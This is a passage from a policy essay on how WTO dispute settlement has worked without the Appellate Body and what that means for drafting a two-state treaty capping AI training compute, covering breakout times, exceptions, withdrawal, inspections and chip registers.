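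Other complaints concern what the Appellate Body decided. If a state-owned Chinese mill sells cheap steel to a manufacturer, the United States wants to count the discount as a government subsidy because the government controls the mill. The Appellate Body held that control was not enough and that the mill must exercise governmental authority, which is much harder to prove. USTR argues that such rulings favoured state-run economies over market ones. This complaint rests on a constitutional objection that three people in Geneva were adding to obligations Congress had approved.

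The procedural complaints are well founded. The 90-day limit is in the treaty text, and other governments shared some of the American irritation. But the complaints are a weaker reason for closing the court, because in 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted principles that addressed most of them, and the United States rejected the draft without proposing its own. Closing the court has not removed its case law either. Robert Howse, a law professor at New York University, read all the panel rulings from the first years after 2019 and reports in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the panels kept applying the Appellate Body's precedents with few changes.

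A large group of members now proposes every month to start filling the seats on the Appellate Body. Colombia presented the proposal for 132 members on 24 November 2026, and it failed for the 102nd time. The United States said it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body creating new rights or obligations between 2000 and 2019, and it would not accept that the body should operate fully while talks on reforming it continued. Colombia replied that the dispute rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise. This reading looks right, but the only court that could rule on it is the Appellate Body, whose seats are empty.

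Reform is not close. Ministers meeting in Yaoundé in March 2026 could not agree even on a one-page statement and a plan for further talks (Spisak 2026, *WTO reform after Yaoundé*). Members have since held information sessions on dispute settlement, one of them partly about making panel reports final. That would end appeals, so members could no longer block rulings by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body, which Van den Bossche once chaired, to stay out of action for years.

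### The ruling on clean-energy tax credits

In March 2024 China filed a WTO complaint, DS623, about the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law through which Congress subsidised clean energy. Developers of wind and solar projects could claim a tax credit, plus a bonus if all of a project's steel and iron and a share of its manufactured components came from the United States. That share started at 40% and would rise to 55%. WTO members set up a panel that September, and the director-general named the panellists in December, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States — Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act*.

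The United States did not dispute that the bonus broke three WTO agreements. It relied entirely on Article XX(a) of the GATT, which excuses measures necessary to protect public morals. It argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through theft of trade secrets, forced labour and unfair competition, and that Americans consider all of these wrong.

The panel published its report on 30 January 2026. It accepted that theft and forced labour offend American public morals. But Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* explains that the panel did not believe Congress had designed the bonus with morals in mind. A developer that used Chinese steel lost the bonus but still collected the basic credit, so the law still subsidised projects that used supposedly immoral goods. The steel rule also shut out Canada, Japan and the EU, while the components rule left room for Chinese parts. Officials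 and senators had promoted the law as a way to secure energy supplies and rebuild manufacturing. China had also submitted American orders pursuing "dominance" in energy and AI, which made the panel doubt that the United States had a general moral objection to state intervention in markets. The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026.

The same day, USTR (2026) responded that the ruling deepened its doubts about the WTO's capacity to regulate trade. On 23 February, the United States appealed. The next day, at the Dispute Settlement Body, it blocked for the 95th time the proposal to appoint judges (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The October deadline passed without ever having legal force.

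Naidu (2026) points out in *Into the Void* that the American defence was poor. The trade scholar Todd Tucker thought that the GATT's exceptions for conserving natural resources and protecting life would have been more plausible, and suspected that the Trump administration did not want to defend Biden's climate policy. Naidu's explanation, which seems right, is that a government that can keep its measure by appealing has little reason to argue well. A useful result is that the United States put on record that it had broken the rules, which it might not have done if the admission had had consequences.

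China therefore got an authoritative finding but no right to act on it. Zhou expected the finding to have little immediate effect between the two countries, except possibly on their trade negotiations. China had also challenged a tax credit for electric cars. That credit ended, as China wanted, but only because Congress ended it in 2025 for its own reasons.

China has also blocked a ruling by appealing it. It responded to the American steel tariffs immediately with tariffs of its own, which the United States challenged successfully in August 2023. The United States had already appealed the ruling against its steel tariffs, and CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* predicted that China would appeal too. China did so in September. Each government then had a ruling that the other had broken the rules, but both sets of tariffs stayed in place.

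### What states did instead

By April 2025, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings into the void, according to WTO figures in the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*. The United States was the defendant in 11 of those disputes and the complainant in two. At least two more appeals have followed, in the tax credit case and a case about EU duties on Indonesian steel, bringing the total to at least 34. Some no longer matter because the parties have settled.

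Compliance is much harder to count, and no tally of it is comparable to the one for void appeals. A government may amend a law for reasons unrelated to a ruling, do half of what the panel asked, or keep promising to comply. In April 2026 the United States filed the 269th addendum to its status report on a steel case that Japan won in 2001, saying that it would confer with Congress (USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026)). That ruling took full legal effect in the Appellate Body's best years. Howse adds that the EU kept its rules on bananas and hormone-treated beef for years despite authorised retaliation, and that Antigua won the right to suspend American intellectual property rights in a dispute over internet gambling but never found a way to use it.

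**The interim appeal arrangement.** In April 2020 the EU, China and others created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA. It is based on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets any two members settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. Participants agree in advance to take appeals against each other to three arbitrators from a standing pool while the Appellate Body cannot sit. The arbitrators aim to finish in 90 days. Their award binds the parties without a vote on adoption, and the usual steps on compliance and retaliation then apply.

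Nineteen WTO members announced the arrangement, and it had 26 by the end of 2023, counting the EU as one (*Appeals after the Appellate Body*). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 in March 2026, or 61 if the EU's states are counted separately. They include Japan and, through the EU, the Netherlands, which both matter to the supply of chip-making machines. The United States, India, South Korea and Taiwan do not take part.

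The MPIA has produced two awards in more than six years. The first, in 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia lost, and in December 2025 it reported that it had changed its procedures. The second, in July 2025, concerned Chinese court orders that barred patent holders from suing over the same patents abroad. When the EU complained, the panel sided with China, but the arbitrators reversed that ruling, holding that a state must not frustrate the protection of intellectual property in other countries (Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*).

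There have been only two awards, partly because many disputes between participants never reach that stage. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, notes that Australia and Canada settled a case about wine, and that nobody appealed the panel report on Costa Rica's restrictions on Mexican avocados. A state has less to gain from appealing to cause delay when it knows the appeal will be decided. Still, both awards concerned fairly narrow commercial matters, and it remains unclear whether a participant would obey an award on something it considered vital.

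The arrangement is limited because joining is voluntary. The EU repeatedly asked Indonesia to use it in the steel case, and Indonesia declined. Both sides then appealed into the void, even though the EU is the MPIA's main sponsor. India has a more principled reason for staying out. It argues that if the substitute works well enough for its members, pressure on the United States to restore the Appellate Body will fade.

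**Promises not to appeal.** Two states can also agree beforehand to accept the panel's report as final. Indonesia and Vietnam did this in March 2019, nine months before the Appellate Body stopped working, in a dispute over Indonesian duties on steel. Their agreement covered the later panel that would judge Indonesia's compliance, and applied only if too few judges were left to hear an appeal. Such a promise is easy to arrange and needs no arbitrators. But a bad panel ruling stands, and states will mostly accept that risk when the stakes are modest. In a dispute over medicines, Turkey and the EU instead agreed on appeal arbitration for that case alone.

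Some governments deliberately delay the adoption of a panel report while they negotiate a settlement. In April 2023, a panel ruled for Taiwan in a dispute over India's tariffs on electronics, and the two governments have repeatedly asked WTO members to postpone adoption, most recently to October 2026 (Third World Network). China and Turkey are doing the same with a July 2026 report on electric vehicles. Either party could ask for adoption at any time, but the other could then block it by appealing, so neither has much reason to ask.

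Countries can also still make a deal after one of them appeals into the void. Thailand had blocked two rulings on its treatment of Philippine cigarettes, and in December 2020 the two countries agreed to talks with a facilitator. In June 2023 India and the United States ended six disputes, including one in which India had appealed into the void. As part of the deal, India dropped extra duties on American almonds, apples and lentils, and the United States eased the entry of some Indian steel and aluminium. The two governments had enough disputes to trade one against another, and no ruling produced the deal.

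The EU changed its Enforcement Regulation in February 2021 so that it could retaliate without the WTO's permission when a ruling is blocked. It may withdraw trade benefits up to the value of the harm if a panel has upheld at least some of its claims and the other state has both appealed to a body that cannot hear the case and refused interim arbitration. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. Both laws are in tension with WTO rules, which forbid members to retaliate without authorisation. The EU relies on the general law of countermeasures to justify its own.

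Indonesia, which had banned exports of nickel ore, a raw material for stainless steel, was the obvious first target. The EU won before a panel in November 2022, Indonesia appealed into the void within days, and in July 2023 the European Commission began consulting on whether to use the regulation. The legal blog Afronomicslaw interpreted this as a message that "'appeals into the void' are void", and objected that only powerful members can send it. The EU had not retaliated by the time the two sides finished negotiating a trade agreement in September 2025. The threat may have helped the negotiation, but both sides had many other reasons to want an agreement, so the case is weak evidence of whether the regulation works.

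The EU lost two cases on its treatment of palm oil fuels, to Malaysia and to Indonesia, and let both rulings stand by not appealing. The Commission amended the rules in April 2026 to comply, but the European Parliament objected to the amendments in July, as EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) reported. Indonesia, which had blocked the nickel ruling, was by then seeking the right to retaliate over palm oil. The Commission seems to have meant to comply, but it did not control the Parliament.

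### The GATT's record before 1995

Under the GATT, which preceded the WTO, members adopted panel reports by consensus, so the losing state could veto the ruling against it. For most of that period, a state accused of a violation could also veto the creation of the panel. Van den Bossche (2022) calls this system dysfunctional in *Is there a Future for the WTO Appellate Body*.

Robert Hudec, an American trade lawyer, took a more favorable view of GATT dispute settlement after measuring its results. In *Enforcing International Trade Law* (1993), he traced the outcomes of 207 complaints filed from 1948 to 1989. Many ended in a settlement or lapsed without a ruling. Of the complaints Hudec judged legally valid, about three in five brought the complainant full satisfaction and most of the others brought partial satisfaction, for a combined success rate of nearly nine in ten. In the 1980s, when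 governments brought more and harder cases, the rate was roughly four in five.

These figures probably overstate how well a court without compulsory power works. Hudec's denominator excludes invalid complaints and violations that nobody complained about. States choose which cases to bring, and a government that expected a veto on a sensitive matter might never have filed. "Partial satisfaction" is a broad category, and the coding relies on one scholar's judgement of diplomatic records. The study does not show that rulings caused the outcomes. In the 1980s the United States was also threatening tariffs under its own trade law, with or without a GATT ruling, and some defendants may have yielded to those threats.

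The figures also don't measure how long satisfaction took. In 1976 a panel ruled against an American tax break for exporters. The United States delayed adoption of the ruling until 1981, and in 1984 Congress replaced the tax break with another for exporters, which the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against in 2000. Hudec would count the repeal as at least a partial success, with some justification.

Even so, the losing state usually allowed the report to be adopted and usually took some action in response, most likely because each government expected to be a complainant again. A country that vetoed a ruling on its cheese quotas risked a veto when it sued over its partner's car tariffs. Using the veto was also embarrassing, because the winner could put the report back on the agenda and make the loser object again. An appeal into the void is easier on the loser, who files once and need not defend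 the decision at later meetings. The GATT's record is therefore probably too optimistic a guide, even for trade disputes today.

### What carries over to a compute cap

An agreement between two rivals to limit training runs would create very little of that pressure. The GATT's members traded thousands of products with dozens of partners every year, so a member could give way in a dispute over olives to keep some leverage for one over steel. A compute cap is one number, and a party either exceeded it or did not. If the victim has no other business before the same body, the offender loses nothing by blocking the victim's case.

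Governments also seem more likely to block rulings when more is at stake. The United States let the olive case, worth $13.64 million a year, run to the end. It blocked the steel rulings and the ruling on clean-energy credits, which were part of a package that the Congressional Budget Office expected to cost $825 billion over ten years. This is only a tendency, since plenty of rulings in small cases have been blocked too. But a forbidden training run would matter to a government at least as much as steel does, so drafters should assume that the loser will block whatever it can.

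WTO dispute settlement is also slow. The panel on tax credits reported 22 months after China's complaint, while a large site could finish a training run in weeks. Under WTO rules, a government that loses has to withdraw the offending measure but owes nothing for the harm already done. That makes sense for a tariff, which stops doing harm when the government lifts it. But a trained model remains after the run ends, and its developer can copy it, so an order to stop training would come too late. Hudec's success rate includes eventual compliance, which may be worth nothing for a compute cap.

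Howse points out that governments kept bringing WTO cases after 2019, which they probably would not have done if unenforceable findings were useless to them. The EU's regulation can also allow it to act on a finding under its own law. An AI agreement could therefore benefit from an expert panel with no power to issue orders, provided that the accused state could not stop the panel from meeting or publishing its findings.

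The timing of consent matters more than its scope. In 2020 China accepted a process that produced a ruling against it in 2025. Indonesia was asked to accept the same process when it already had a dispute with the EU, and it refused. Parties to an AI agreement would have to agree on the procedure, and on who appoints the experts if one side will not, before either had anything to hide. The WTO's requirement that appointments be made by consensus let a single government close its court, and the same requirement in a two-state treaty would give each state that power from the first day.

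Drafters could also try to recreate the GATT's many stakes by tying the cap to things the parties exchange regularly, such as chip export licences or access to each other's cloud services. The victim could then withdraw these gradually, and the offender would have something to lose at each step. The risk, as Sheehan warned, is that governments would start to treat safety as something to bargain with. A dispute about chip sales could then bring down the cap.

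## Writing obligations and exits for a treaty without a court

Suppose two rival states, A and B, sign a treaty that bars each from carrying out a training run above 10^27 FLOP, or letting a company do so, unless both approve. They have no court and no prospect of agreeing on one. If B accuses A of a forbidden run and A denies it, nobody can settle the dispute, and the treaty's wording largely determines which state gains from the stalemate. The drafters therefore need to know how quickly A could cheat, what excuses the text would give it, and how it could leave.

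### How quickly a state could break the cap

Breakout time is how long a state would need to complete a forbidden run with the chips that it could hide or divert from permitted work. It equals the size of the run divided by the combined speed of the chips. The reference chip in this example performs 5 x 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 2 x 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 23 million days of work by one chip. More chips shorten it in proportion:

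| Reference chips | Run of 10^27 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 years | 6.3 years | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 230 days | 23 days | under 6 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 23 days | 2.3 days | about half an hour |

The shortest times are too optimistic, because chips lose more time to communication as their number grows.

The same calculation gives a limit on uncounted chips. If B wants a secret run to take at least 180 days, A must have fewer than about 129,000 of them. With a cap of 10^24, the limit would be 129. The larger stock would draw well over 100 megawatts, while the smaller one would fit in a few server racks in an ordinary office building. The limit has to cover all of A's uncounted chips together, since several sites with fast connections can work on one run.

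Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with the lower cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt progress toward AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. They chose low numbers because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. As a result, governments would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With the same two-year margin, A and B could ignore clusters of up to about 32,000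 reference chips.

Declared chips can be misused as well as hidden ones. If A has a million declared chips that run chatbots, it could switch them to training and finish a forbidden run in 23 days. The draft has governments update their chip registers every 90 days, which is long enough for three such runs, so it also gives inspectors ongoing access to the chips.

A fixed cap also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.1 x 10^26 in two years, and A could train it on 100,000 chips in 26 days without breaking the treaty. In a little over six years, the same model would take 10^24 FLOP. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed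 by a factor of about seven.

In Scher and colleagues' draft, officials can lower the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. A state that benefits from a loose cap can therefore keep it by refusing. A and B could reverse this by writing a schedule into the treaty, so that the cap falls by a set factor each year unless both agree to hold it. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller sites each year, and after about six years they would be searching for stocks of 129 chips. Scher and colleagues would instead ban research that makes AI more efficient. This would address the reason the cap has to fall, but such research may need only a few people and ordinary computers, and the draft relies on interviews, auditors and whistleblowers to detect it. A falling cap that holds for several years seems a more realistic aim for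 two rivals than a research ban that neither can check.

### What counts as one run

If the treaty does not define a run carefully, A can split one by stopping at 9 x 10^26 FLOP, calling the model finished, and then starting another run to improve it. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, but they do not specify in their definitions that successive runs on the same model add up. A and B should count all the computation that went into a model and any earlier model it descends from.

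Chips can also do arithmetic faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer could claim that its operations were only half-size. The draft closes this loophole by counting operations both as performed and as converted to a standard 16-bit format, and using the higher total.

A's duty has to cover its companies. Scher and colleagues' wording, under which each party agrees not to permit such a run by "any entity within its jurisdiction", makes the government responsible even without proof that it ordered the run. It is less clear whether A is responsible when one of its companies rents chips in a third country. The safest rule makes A responsible for runs on its territory and for runs by its companies anywhere.

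A and B should also decide in advance how to treat a small overrun. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would call for consultation and not count as violations. A similar margin would let A admit to an accidental overrun that it would otherwise have a reason to hide.

Joint approval also needs a default for when no decision is made. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a medium-sized run if the inspecting agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. For A and B, silence should mean refusal, because a stalemate then leaves the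 cap in force. Each could block the other's harmless runs, but would expect the same in return.

### Exceptions for security

The easiest clause to draft would copy GATT Article XXI and let A exceed the cap whenever it considers this necessary for its security. Schill and Briese (2009) argue in *If the State Considers* that courts can still review self-judging clauses for good faith, but A and B have no court. A could train the model, cite its security if B found out, and remain a party with the right to inspect B's data centres. B would then have to either stay under a cap that A had ignored or make its own security claim.

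A narrower exception would list the circumstances in which a party may exceed the cap, such as an armed attack, but someone would also have to decide whether those circumstances exist. Even with a judge, a narrow exception can reward states for making relations worse. Under the WTO panels' strict test, a state that wants to use the exception must show what Kim (2025) sums up as war or a complete severance of relations. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) warns that governments could adopt harsher policies, such as ending economic relations, to prove that friendly relations no longer exist, and reverse them years later. That incentive could be dangerous in an AI treaty between rivals.

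The drafters could limit what a party does under the exception as well as when it may use it. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* observes that "national security" is inherently indeterminate, since what counts as a threat depends on a state's resources and tolerance of risk, and that the same measure can serve either security or commerce. A and B could avoid arguing about motives by allowing, for instance, one run a year for defence, of up to 2 x 10^27 FLOP, with advance notice and inspectors present, since both could check those terms. But such an exception would amount to a higher cap for military models, and the parties might find it simpler to negotiate one openly.

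### Paying for an exception

A treaty could also let A put its security first but require it to compensate the other parties for what they lose. Trade law already has the non-violation complaint for lost benefits, but CSIS's *Straight to Rebalancing* reports that no such complaint has ever succeeded at the WTO. The complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated, which is difficult when the treaty has always had a security exception. A panel must still find that the measure broke no rule, which is the question the United States wants to keep away from panels. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state that wins may retaliate.

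In *Saving the WTO from the national security exception* (2023), Maruyama, a former general counsel at USTR, and Wolff, a former deputy head of the WTO, propose removing most of the litigation over national security claims. Under one version of their plan, a state that cites security negotiates compensation with the countries it has harmed. If they don't agree within about 60 days, those countries may withdraw trade benefits of equal value without asking the WTO's permission. The first state may dispute only the amount, so nobody rules on whether its security claim was genuine.

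The Biden administration's proposal of December 2024 was more cautious. The harmed state would give up its right to challenge the security claim. The state that made the claim would not contest that it owed something, as long as the harmed state had not already retaliated. An arbitrator would then set the amount, and the harmed state could raise tariffs up to that amount. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, reproduces the guidelines and asks whether the United States, which often cites national security, is ready for the number of arbitrations that would follow.

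The CSIS article objects that this would teach governments to ask for forgiveness rather than permission. Maruyama and Wolff reply that governments already have every incentive to use the exception, and that an automatic consequence would restrain them. They seem right about trade, where the present alternative is a ruling that the loser can block by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

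Rebalancing is harder to apply to a compute cap, because economists can estimate the harm from a tariff in dollars but not the harm from a trained model. A and B could instead rebalance in kind, so that if A trains a model with 3 x 10^27 FLOP, B may do the same. This needs no arbitrator, and it works well if the cap is meant to keep either side from gaining a lead. If the cap is meant to keep dangerous models from existing, rebalancing in kind makes the problem worse, because it lets B train a second one.

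They could instead write a schedule of penalties into the treaty. For every 10^26 FLOP above the cap, B could withhold a stated number of chip export licences or a stated amount of access to its cloud services, and A would promise not to challenge this at the WTO. A would report its overruns only if the penalty for a declared run were clearly lower than the penalty for a hidden one. The penalty for a declared run also has to be high enough that A would not accept it in order to train a much larger model. The schedule therefore suits small overruns better than a run ten times the cap.

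### Leaving openly

Arms control treaties usually have no general security exception, but their withdrawal clauses let each party judge for itself whether its security interests justify leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but Article X lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause with 90 days' notice.

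No one can review A's reasons for leaving, just as no one can review its reasons for using an exception, and Schill and Briese count exit clauses as one type of self-judging clause. But a self-judging exception lets A exceed the cap while B still has to respect it. If A withdraws instead, B learns of it in advance, and both are free when the notice period ends. A then loses B's restraint, which was presumably why it signed. The drawback of withdrawal is that a two-party treaty ends when one side leaves, whereas an exception might have let it survive a single crisis.

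North Korea showed how a party can abuse the notice period. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with the NPT, demanded access to two suspect sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw. It suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing and that only one day of the original notice remained. The other parties never agreed on whether this was valid. The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

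Part of this was a drafting problem. A clause could provide that a suspended withdrawal notice lapses and that a new one starts the full period again. But the more serious failure was that other governments did not stop the programme, despite more than three years' warning between the exit and the test. Scher and colleagues likewise conclude that sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

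For A and B, the length of notice should depend on breakout time. If A has a million chips, it could complete its run 23 days after the treaty stops binding it, so three months' notice would give B about 113 days' warning and a year's notice about 388. If B has only 100,000 chips and both start when the notice expires, B finishes almost seven months after A. Longer notice may therefore not help B unless B can use the time to buy chips, find allies or negotiate.

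The treaty could release B from the cap as soon as A gives notice. With a year's notice, B could then finish its run before A could lawfully begin. But the more A would lose by leaving openly, the more reason it has to stay and cheat. Scher and colleagues' withdrawal article has this problem in an extreme form. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its registered AI clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. A government that had decided to build a forbidden model would be very unlikely to give up the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the two powers could install switches in each other's data centres that let either permanently shut off the other's chips. That would make exit much harder,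 but each would have to trust the other not to use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

A withdrawal clause can probably demand little more than a year's notice and a public statement of reasons. Inspectors should stay until the notice period ends, and for some months afterwards if the withdrawing state agrees. These terms would not stop a determined state from leaving, but they give it some reason to do so openly.

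### Keeping secrets without closing the gates

A can also invoke security when B asks to inspect a data centre. When a WTO member withholds information under Article XXI(a) of the GATT, the other side in a trade dispute loses access to some documents. In a compute treaty, the same right would let A turn inspectors away from any site it chose, and B would have no evidence.

A's fears would still be reasonable, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set in training, has the model, and military data centres hold secrets unrelated to training runs. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

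How much B needs to see depends on what the treaty forbids. To check a cap on FLOP, B has to know how many chips A has, how long they ran, and whether they were training a model. It does not need the weights, the code or the data. Scher and colleagues ask for much more, partly because they also restrict training methods. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, a government must provide all the training code and supervised access to the data. Inspectors may not remove storage devices, but the treaty's technical body may ask for copies of the model, and it must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Another article bars parties from models they did not train. No court can reconcile these provisions, and either power might cite that article to refuse to hand over a model. Under the *Tentative Draft*, the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds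 a violation. That protects secrets better if both rivals trust the agency's staff. A and B could avoid most of this difficulty by collecting less information.

A high cap also helps here. Under a cap of 10^27, the treaty could exempt any site without enough power for about 30,000 chips, which would exclude many military bases. At larger sites, the treaty could let A refuse entry if it gave reasons, as France had to do for Djibouti. Since A and B have no court, refusal should carry a consequence. If A offered no other proof within a fixed period, B could assume that every chip at the site had spent the whole time training one model. A site with 200,000 chips that stayed closed for 120 days could have completed 24 million chip-days, slightly more than a forbidden run requires.

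### Who can block an inspection

Scher and colleagues' draft has a much faster dispute procedure than the WTO's. A party that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the case goes to an Executive Council, which can investigate and find a violation. The Council can then require extra monitoring, order the offender to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

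The council's first members are the United States and China, and both its decisions and challenge inspections need consensus. Either country could therefore veto a finding against itself or block an inspection on its own territory. The procedure could work against any third state, but it stalls in a dispute between these two, which have the most chips. Under the draft, each would then rely on its own intelligence and its right to act on it, by force as a last resort.

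The *Tentative Draft* gives its council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and lets a simple majority approve an inspection, so neither Washington nor Beijing could block one alone. This rule is better for enforcement, but the two governments are less likely to accept it, since both already have a veto in the Security Council and have shown no wish to give it up. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities", and they are probably right about what the two governments would sign.

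Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A and B have no wider membership to hold such a vote, but they could have the same default by allowing each other a fixed number of inspections a year without approval. Scher and colleagues limit inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which would serve as a quota and prevent harassment. They also require the inspected state to approve the inspectors, which A could use to delay inspections. The two sides should agree on a list of inspectors when they sign and let each strike off only a few names.

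A could still lock the gate. But if A and B retained the draft's requirement of access within 24 hours, keeping the gate locked past that deadline would itself be a violation, and B's inspectors could record it from the road without having to prove what was inside.

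## Counting AI chips and looking for hidden data centres

B can inspect only the sites it knows about, so it needs a list of A's AI chips, a way to check that list, and a way to find chips that A left off it. A needs the same from B. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure for this. (Scher later led the team that drafted the treaty with the 10^24 cap.) Each government declares its chips and registers new ones as they leave the factory. Inspectors compare a random sample with the register, cameras monitor the declared sites between visits, and intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites.

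Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track AI chips rather than buildings. In 2024, more than four-fifths of the electricity used by data centres went on work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would find no AI chips in most of them. They would also have to ask to enter buildings that run governments' classified networks.

### The first declaration

A would start by listing every site that holds AI chips, with their number, type and owner. The treaty has to define an AI chip, and Scher and Thiergart borrow the American export-control definition, which depends on a chip's performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centres. That definition leaves out most gaming processors, but Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from Oxford, that the most powerful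 of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

B would then want to know whether A's total is believable. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates them from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The total sold had tripled that year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. Sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, makers would sell some 33 million more in 2026, bringing the total to over 50 million.

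These figures are too rough to reveal a small omission. They come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, where most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two and the totals don't account for scrapped chips. China has received about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022, which would be roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A breakout time of 180 days allows 129,000 uncounted chips, which is about 6% of that stock and well inside the margin of error. A comparison with sales would therefore catch a government that hid half its chips, but not one that hid 5%.

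Many of China's chips also arrived in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The estimate combines two methods, the first of which adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists alleged had left legal supply chains, nearly 300,000, and scales up the total by assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The second multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each seemed to sell. The methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. The combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because the detection rate is largely a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

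A single owner of 660,000 reference chips could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 35 days. Even with the low estimate of the chip count, the run would take 80 days. The chips are in fact spread among many buyers, and some are in ordinary commercial data centres, but a government could requisition them. To meet the 180-day standard, the first declaration would have to cover about four-fifths of the 660,000 chips.

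The main obstacle to getting owners to declare smuggled chips is that an honest entry in the register could identify a broker, a supplier and a violation of American law. China could easily promise its companies immunity, since selling the chips is legal there. The United States would have to promise not to use the register for prosecutions or demand the chips back. That would be unpopular, but without it the register would start with a gap several times larger than the cap can tolerate.

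The American declaration would be easier to compile, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The other 29% still came to almost 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and was spread among many owners around the world.

Some chips, including the H100, hold a secret key that lets them prove their identity over a network, so in principle owners could count them without inspectors. But the count would include only the chips that an owner chose to connect. In 2026 the first declaration has to rely on paperwork and manual counts.

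### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are much easier to track. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record serial numbers in a register as the chips leave the factory, and owners would update the register whenever a chip moved or changed owner.

Under a 1987 treaty between Washington and Moscow that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) cites this as the model of inspection between two rivals. But watching trucks wouldn't be enough for chips, which are small enough to carry out in a coat pocket. Inspectors would have to stand inside the plant, where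 workers test and package the chips, and manufacturers guard those processes closely.

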